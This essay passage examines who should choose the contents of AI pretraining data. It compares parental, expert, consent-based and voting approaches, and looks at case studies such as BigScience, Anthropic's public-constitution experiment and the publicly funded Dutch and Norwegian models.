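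The political philosopher Amy Gutmann tried to allow for both cases in *Democratic Education* (1987). She argued that citizens, parents and professional educators should share authority over schools, because none of them has a good enough claim to rule alone. Elected boards may make choices that experts think mistaken, but only within two limits. Nonrepression bars the state, and any group within it, from using schooling to stifle rational discussion of different ways of living. Nondiscrimination bars schools from shutting any child out of the education that citizens need. A majority gets its authority from public argument, so it can't use that authority to leave future citizens unable to argue. The Arkansas ban fails the nonrepression test, while a reading list that includes Bible stories may well pass it, provided pupils can question them.

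Other philosophers put parents first. In *To Whom Do Children Belong?* (2016), Melissa Moschella argues that parents have authority because they need it to carry out duties to their children that nobody else can fully take over. This authority doesn't come from the state, she says, and the state should step in only for serious failures such as abuse. William Galston, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), defends families who live by faith or tradition, and doubts that a free society should make every child examine their family's way of life. Gutmann replies that a child is a future citizen as well as a member of a family, and that parents can be as repressive as governments. In a 1995 article she took the schools' side in the Hawkins County dispute.

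Most of the case for letting parents decide does not apply to AI, because most users are adults and nobody has a parent's authority over them. The remaining claim, that adults should choose for themselves, is an argument for consent rather than parental authority. Gutmann's first limit applies better because it restrains whoever holds power, elected or not. A developer would violate it by filtering out criticism of AI companies, as would a government that made developers filter out criticism of the government.

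Gutmann could assume that a school district has known voters. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but most of the people who use their models can't vote in the United States. If a developer's home government may choose training data for all of a model's users, then China's rules are as legitimate for a Brazilian who uses a Chinese model as California's are for a Brazilian who uses ChatGPT.

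### Experts

In 2013 a reviewer who rejected evolution nearly kept a leading biology textbook out of Texas schools. The board was right to give teachers and professors priority on its panels the following year, because a vote is a poor way to decide whether species evolve.

Experts also decide things their expertise doesn't cover. The educators on California's history panel knew more history than most voters, but their request to avoid the word "massacre" was partly a judgement about how to treat the people involved. Similarly, engineers can measure which mixture of text raises a model's test scores, but they have no special knowledge of whether a diary deserves less space than a chemistry lesson.

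Experts in different countries also agree more in some fields than in others. Cardiologists in Lagos and Lyon would probably agree on which web pages about heart attacks are sound, but historians in Seoul and Tokyo might disagree about pages on Japanese rule in Korea. A developer that consulted only one group of historians would be taking a side.

### Hearings and reasons

Vicki Baggett failed to persuade the Escambia committee to remove *And Tango Makes Three*, but she made her case to people who had read the book, and she could appeal. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar argument about AI by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept those chosen through a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage.

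A careful procedure can still apply a bad rule. China's inspectors look for subversion of state power by drawing random samples and applying published pass rates, which is more rigorous than anything the leading American developers have described. Someone whose essay on democracy fails the inspection has no reason to accept the result just because the sampling was sound.

For a model with users everywhere, this approach has the advantage of not needing an electorate. A developer can send its reasons to a reader in Nairobi as easily as to one in San Francisco. But the staff who hear a complaint have to be able to read the disputed text, so a company with no Swahili speakers can't properly consider a Swahili newspaper's complaint.

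### Consent

When 56 families in Montgomery County asked the schools to excuse their children from certain books, other children could go on reading them without anyone having to settle the dispute over the books. In Hawkins County, however, one boy went back to his school because his family couldn't afford another, so his return did not show consent.

It is also unclear whose consent matters for training data. A newspaper can refuse to supply its articles, but its readers, the people in its stories and the model's users have no say in that decision. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, propose building models from text that people contribute willingly, as volunteers do for Wikipedia. They concede that this might not produce enough text and that volunteers have biases too. They also argue that workers increasingly can't refuse to use generative AI and remain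 competitive, which weakens the idea that users consent by continuing to use it. Choosing among models helps only if the models were trained on different text.

### Customers, voters or everyone affected?

Customers have the simplest claim, because they pay for the model and a developer has to keep them. But a company that listens to customers will usually give more weight to those who spend more. A bank with 50,000 subscriptions will matter more than a village school, and the clinic with the sexual-health page won't matter unless it subscribes, even if thousands of its patients ask a chatbot for advice.

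Voters in the developer's home state, unlike customers, can pass laws the developer has to obey, so they have a responsibility for preventing serious harm. But this power doesn't give them any insight into how much Welsh a corpus should contain, and a Welsh speaker has far more at stake in that question than a Californian.

Giving a say to everyone affected by a decision seems fairest. But the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He concluded that the safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly the whole world. That conclusion is not so absurd for a widely used model, but nobody could hold a worldwide vote.

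As a more practical start, Tarkowski suggests that developers work with affected communities and the institutions that look after texts. These institutions can represent people who will never comment on a corpus themselves, but they can also drown out those people's views. A national library, for example, may know little about what a migrant community in the same country wants.

### Voting on kinds of text

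Most proposals for public control of AI concern laws or a finished model's behaviour. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should also make collective decisions during development, including about training data. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision.

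They assume that people may have opinions about a corpus as a whole but not about individual documents. The organisers would therefore divide the data into types, by source, medium or subject. Each participant would score the types, and a formula would convert the scores into percentages. The developer could use the percentages as a target for the corpus or as weights in training. In a separate ballot, participants would mark the types they want left out entirely.

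The choice of formula can determine whether minorities get any share of the corpus. Suppose 100 people have to fill ten equal shares. Sixty want only science, 30 want only news and 10 want only fiction. Under bloc voting, each person has ten votes and casts one for each share. Science beats news by 60 to 30 every time, so it gets all ten shares. Under a proportional rule, every ten people control one share, so science gets six, news three and fiction one.

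Proportional rules suit decisions about a corpus better than many other decisions, because a corpus can be divided into shares. A developer can easily make news 30% of a corpus, whereas a town can't build part of a bridge. The minority's text can also be included without displacing all of the majority's, which may not be possible on a reading list with room for only a few novels.

Real preferences are more mixed, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 60 people want news to make up 20% of the corpus and 40 people want 40%. Averaging their answers gives 28%. If the 40 agree to say 70% instead, the average rises to 40%, the share they wanted. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical thresholds with the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. The median here is 20% whether or not the minority exaggerates. But in the first example the median answer for science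 is 100%, because 60 of the 100 people want nothing else, so the majority again gets the whole corpus. The organisers have to decide whether they are more worried about manipulation or about a majority that ignores everyone else.

They also have to write the ballot. If it has a single entry for religion, a Hindu who votes for more religious text may get Bible commentaries.

### What a fair division leaves open

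Suppose the ten people in the smallest group want articles claiming that vaccines cause autism instead of fiction. A proportional rule would give them a tenth of the corpus, or 593 billion tokens if the corpus were the size of Olmo 3's. Their numbers are a reason to listen to them but not evidence about vaccines. The separate ballot on exclusions could keep the articles out, but 60 people who dislike fiction could use the same ballot to exclude fiction. Someone has to decide which exclusions a majority may vote for, and Gutmann's nonrepression limit is a better guide than another vote.

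Dangerous text is a clearer case. Even if all 100 people wanted detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, their agreement would not justify including the instructions, because an outbreak would also kill people who had no vote. Experts should screen for dangerous text before anyone divides up the rest.

A fair share of the text doesn't guarantee a fair share of influence on the answers, either. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents making up about 1% of the training data greatly changed a model's behavior. A group with a tenth of the text might therefore get far more influence than its share justifies, or almost none if later tuning masked what the model had learned.

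Some groups would also win a larger share of the data than they have text to fill. *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by the European digital policy group Open Future, mentions a web collection with just over 150 billion tokens of Dutch. If Dutch speakers won a tenth of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, the developer would have to use that whole collection about four times. Text in most African languages would run out much sooner.

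Bachmann and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework on a real corpus. They count the general public among the people with a stake in a system, but do not specify who should take part in each decision or how much weight each group should get. They say people should settle those questions democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Choosing the council would raise the same difficulty.

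### BigScience

The largest attempt to share decisions about a pretraining corpus was BigScience, a research collaboration that began in 2021. It was hosted by the AI company Hugging Face and used a French public supercomputer to train the multilingual model BLOOM. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that more than 1,200 people registered. They could trace direct contributions to 365 of these people, and the contributors they could locate lived in 38 countries.

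The participants had real influence over the ROOTS corpus. They chose which languages to include, largely based on which communities had joined and could supply fluent speakers. Volunteers catalogued 252 sources at open events organised with local groups such as Masakhane, an African-language research network. Other participants proposed 456 websites. Native speakers helped set the cleaning rules for their languages, using a tool that showed what each rule would delete. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from sources the participants had selected.

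The other 38% came from an existing web crawl. The organisers added it partly because earlier models had relied on such data, and BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them without it. The team also removed some of the volunteers' choices under a technical rule, which excluded any chosen website with less than 2 megabytes of text (roughly 300,000 English words) left after cleaning. The clinic's website could therefore have been excluded even if a volunteer had nominated it.

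Participation did not create text in languages that had little online. ROOTS has about 1,322 gigabytes in languages of Europe and Asia but 0.4 gigabytes in African languages, about 0.03% of the total. That is better than nothing for languages that most developers ignored, but far from proportional.

The project made decisions by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone directly affected before moving on. When consensus threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help. The contributors were mostly unpaid, and most of the 24 people who answered a survey at the end had a background in computer science. Some complained that English dominated.

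Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, acknowledged the risk that the participants' values would crowd out other people's, and designed a permanent international organisation to reduce it. Local institutions would hold the data under agreements with its suppliers, and would have to remove private or copyrighted text when its owner objected. Lawyers and advocacy groups would advise on new rules. But the supercomputer was available only for a limited time, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team could not fully establish the organisation before training began. The team instead asked some suppliers for explicit permission.

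BigScience shows that hundreds of volunteers can choose much of a corpus together. It is weaker evidence that people outside the project had reason to accept their choices, because the volunteers had selected themselves.

### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, avoided self-selection by recruiting 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. However, they excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot's behaviour and could add their own. Huang and colleagues report that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

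To choose among the statements, the organisers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of the first group and 40% of the second agreed, the score was 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

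This rule protects minorities by giving them something close to a veto, whereas a proportional rule gives them a share. It suits rules of behaviour, such as whether a chatbot should be polite, because these can't be divided in proportion to support. But it would be a poor way to fill a corpus. Among the 100 people who wanted only science, news or fiction, every kind of text would score zero, because no group supports another's choice.

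The researchers tuned one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as race and age, and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question positively than to refuse. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

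None of this affected the pretraining data. The organisers even removed a suggestion that the AI should keep up with all current events, because they couldn't achieve that by changing its principles. All the participants were American, although people in many countries use Anthropic's models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that principles chosen this way apply to every user of the model, including those who disagreed with them.

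### Publicly funded models

Some newer projects have given outsiders a role in pretraining data, but mostly outsiders who own the data. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is building GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model, with two public partners. TNO's *GPT‑NL* reports that the Dutch government has put €13.5 million into the model. In 2025, the publishers of more than 30 news titles agreed to supply their archives. Suppliers and rights holders can join a Content Board and have a say in the model's future. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the Dutch national library has been a member since 2024.

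A voice gives people less power than a vote, and the board exists to look after copyright holders. Journalists whose employers license their articles may have no say, and the people they write about may have none either. Open Future notes that publishers get no payment in advance. Suppliers will share half the net licence revenue, but it is unclear whether journalists will receive any of it.

Requiring consent can also limit how well a model performs. GPT-NL's developers use only text they have positive permission to use, so they leave out most of the open web. Open Future compared an unfinished version of GPT-NL with Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model that uses web pages unless their owners have opted out. The smaller version of Apertus did better on all four Dutch tests, though it wasn't designed for Dutch, and GPT-NL barely beat guessing on factual knowledge. The models differ in other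 ways, and Open Future campaigns for a levy on AI revenue as an alternative to licensing. Still, the gap is large enough to worry anyone who wants a corpus built entirely on permission.

Even a national model depends heavily on text from elsewhere. The 2026 paper *GPT-NL Public Corpus* lists 36 billion tokens of Dutch in the openly licensed part of the training data, alongside about 207 billion of English and 232 billion of computer code from existing collections. Dutch institutions can negotiate over the Dutch text, but others had already made many of the choices about the rest.

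Norway took a similar route. In August 2026 its National Library released free models in both written forms of Norwegian. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* that the library used copyrighted newspaper text in pretraining as well as tuning, and that the state pays for it. The public is at least easier to identify in Norway, because most people who read Norwegian can vote there. This is less true of Dutch, which millions of Belgians speak.

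*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) discusses letting Swiss residents donate data for Apertus as a form of democratic participation. It warns that a complicated system would attract mainly well-educated people, so the data would reflect only their perspectives.

No developer seems to have let a representative sample of the public choose the make-up of a pretraining corpus. Recruiting people should be feasible, since Anthropic did it in 2023, but helping them understand the choice would be harder, because few people know what a model loses when fiction falls from 10% of its training data to 5%. Before the vote, a developer could let participants try tiny models like the Olmo team's, trained on different mixtures, although these would give only a rough idea of how a large model would behave.
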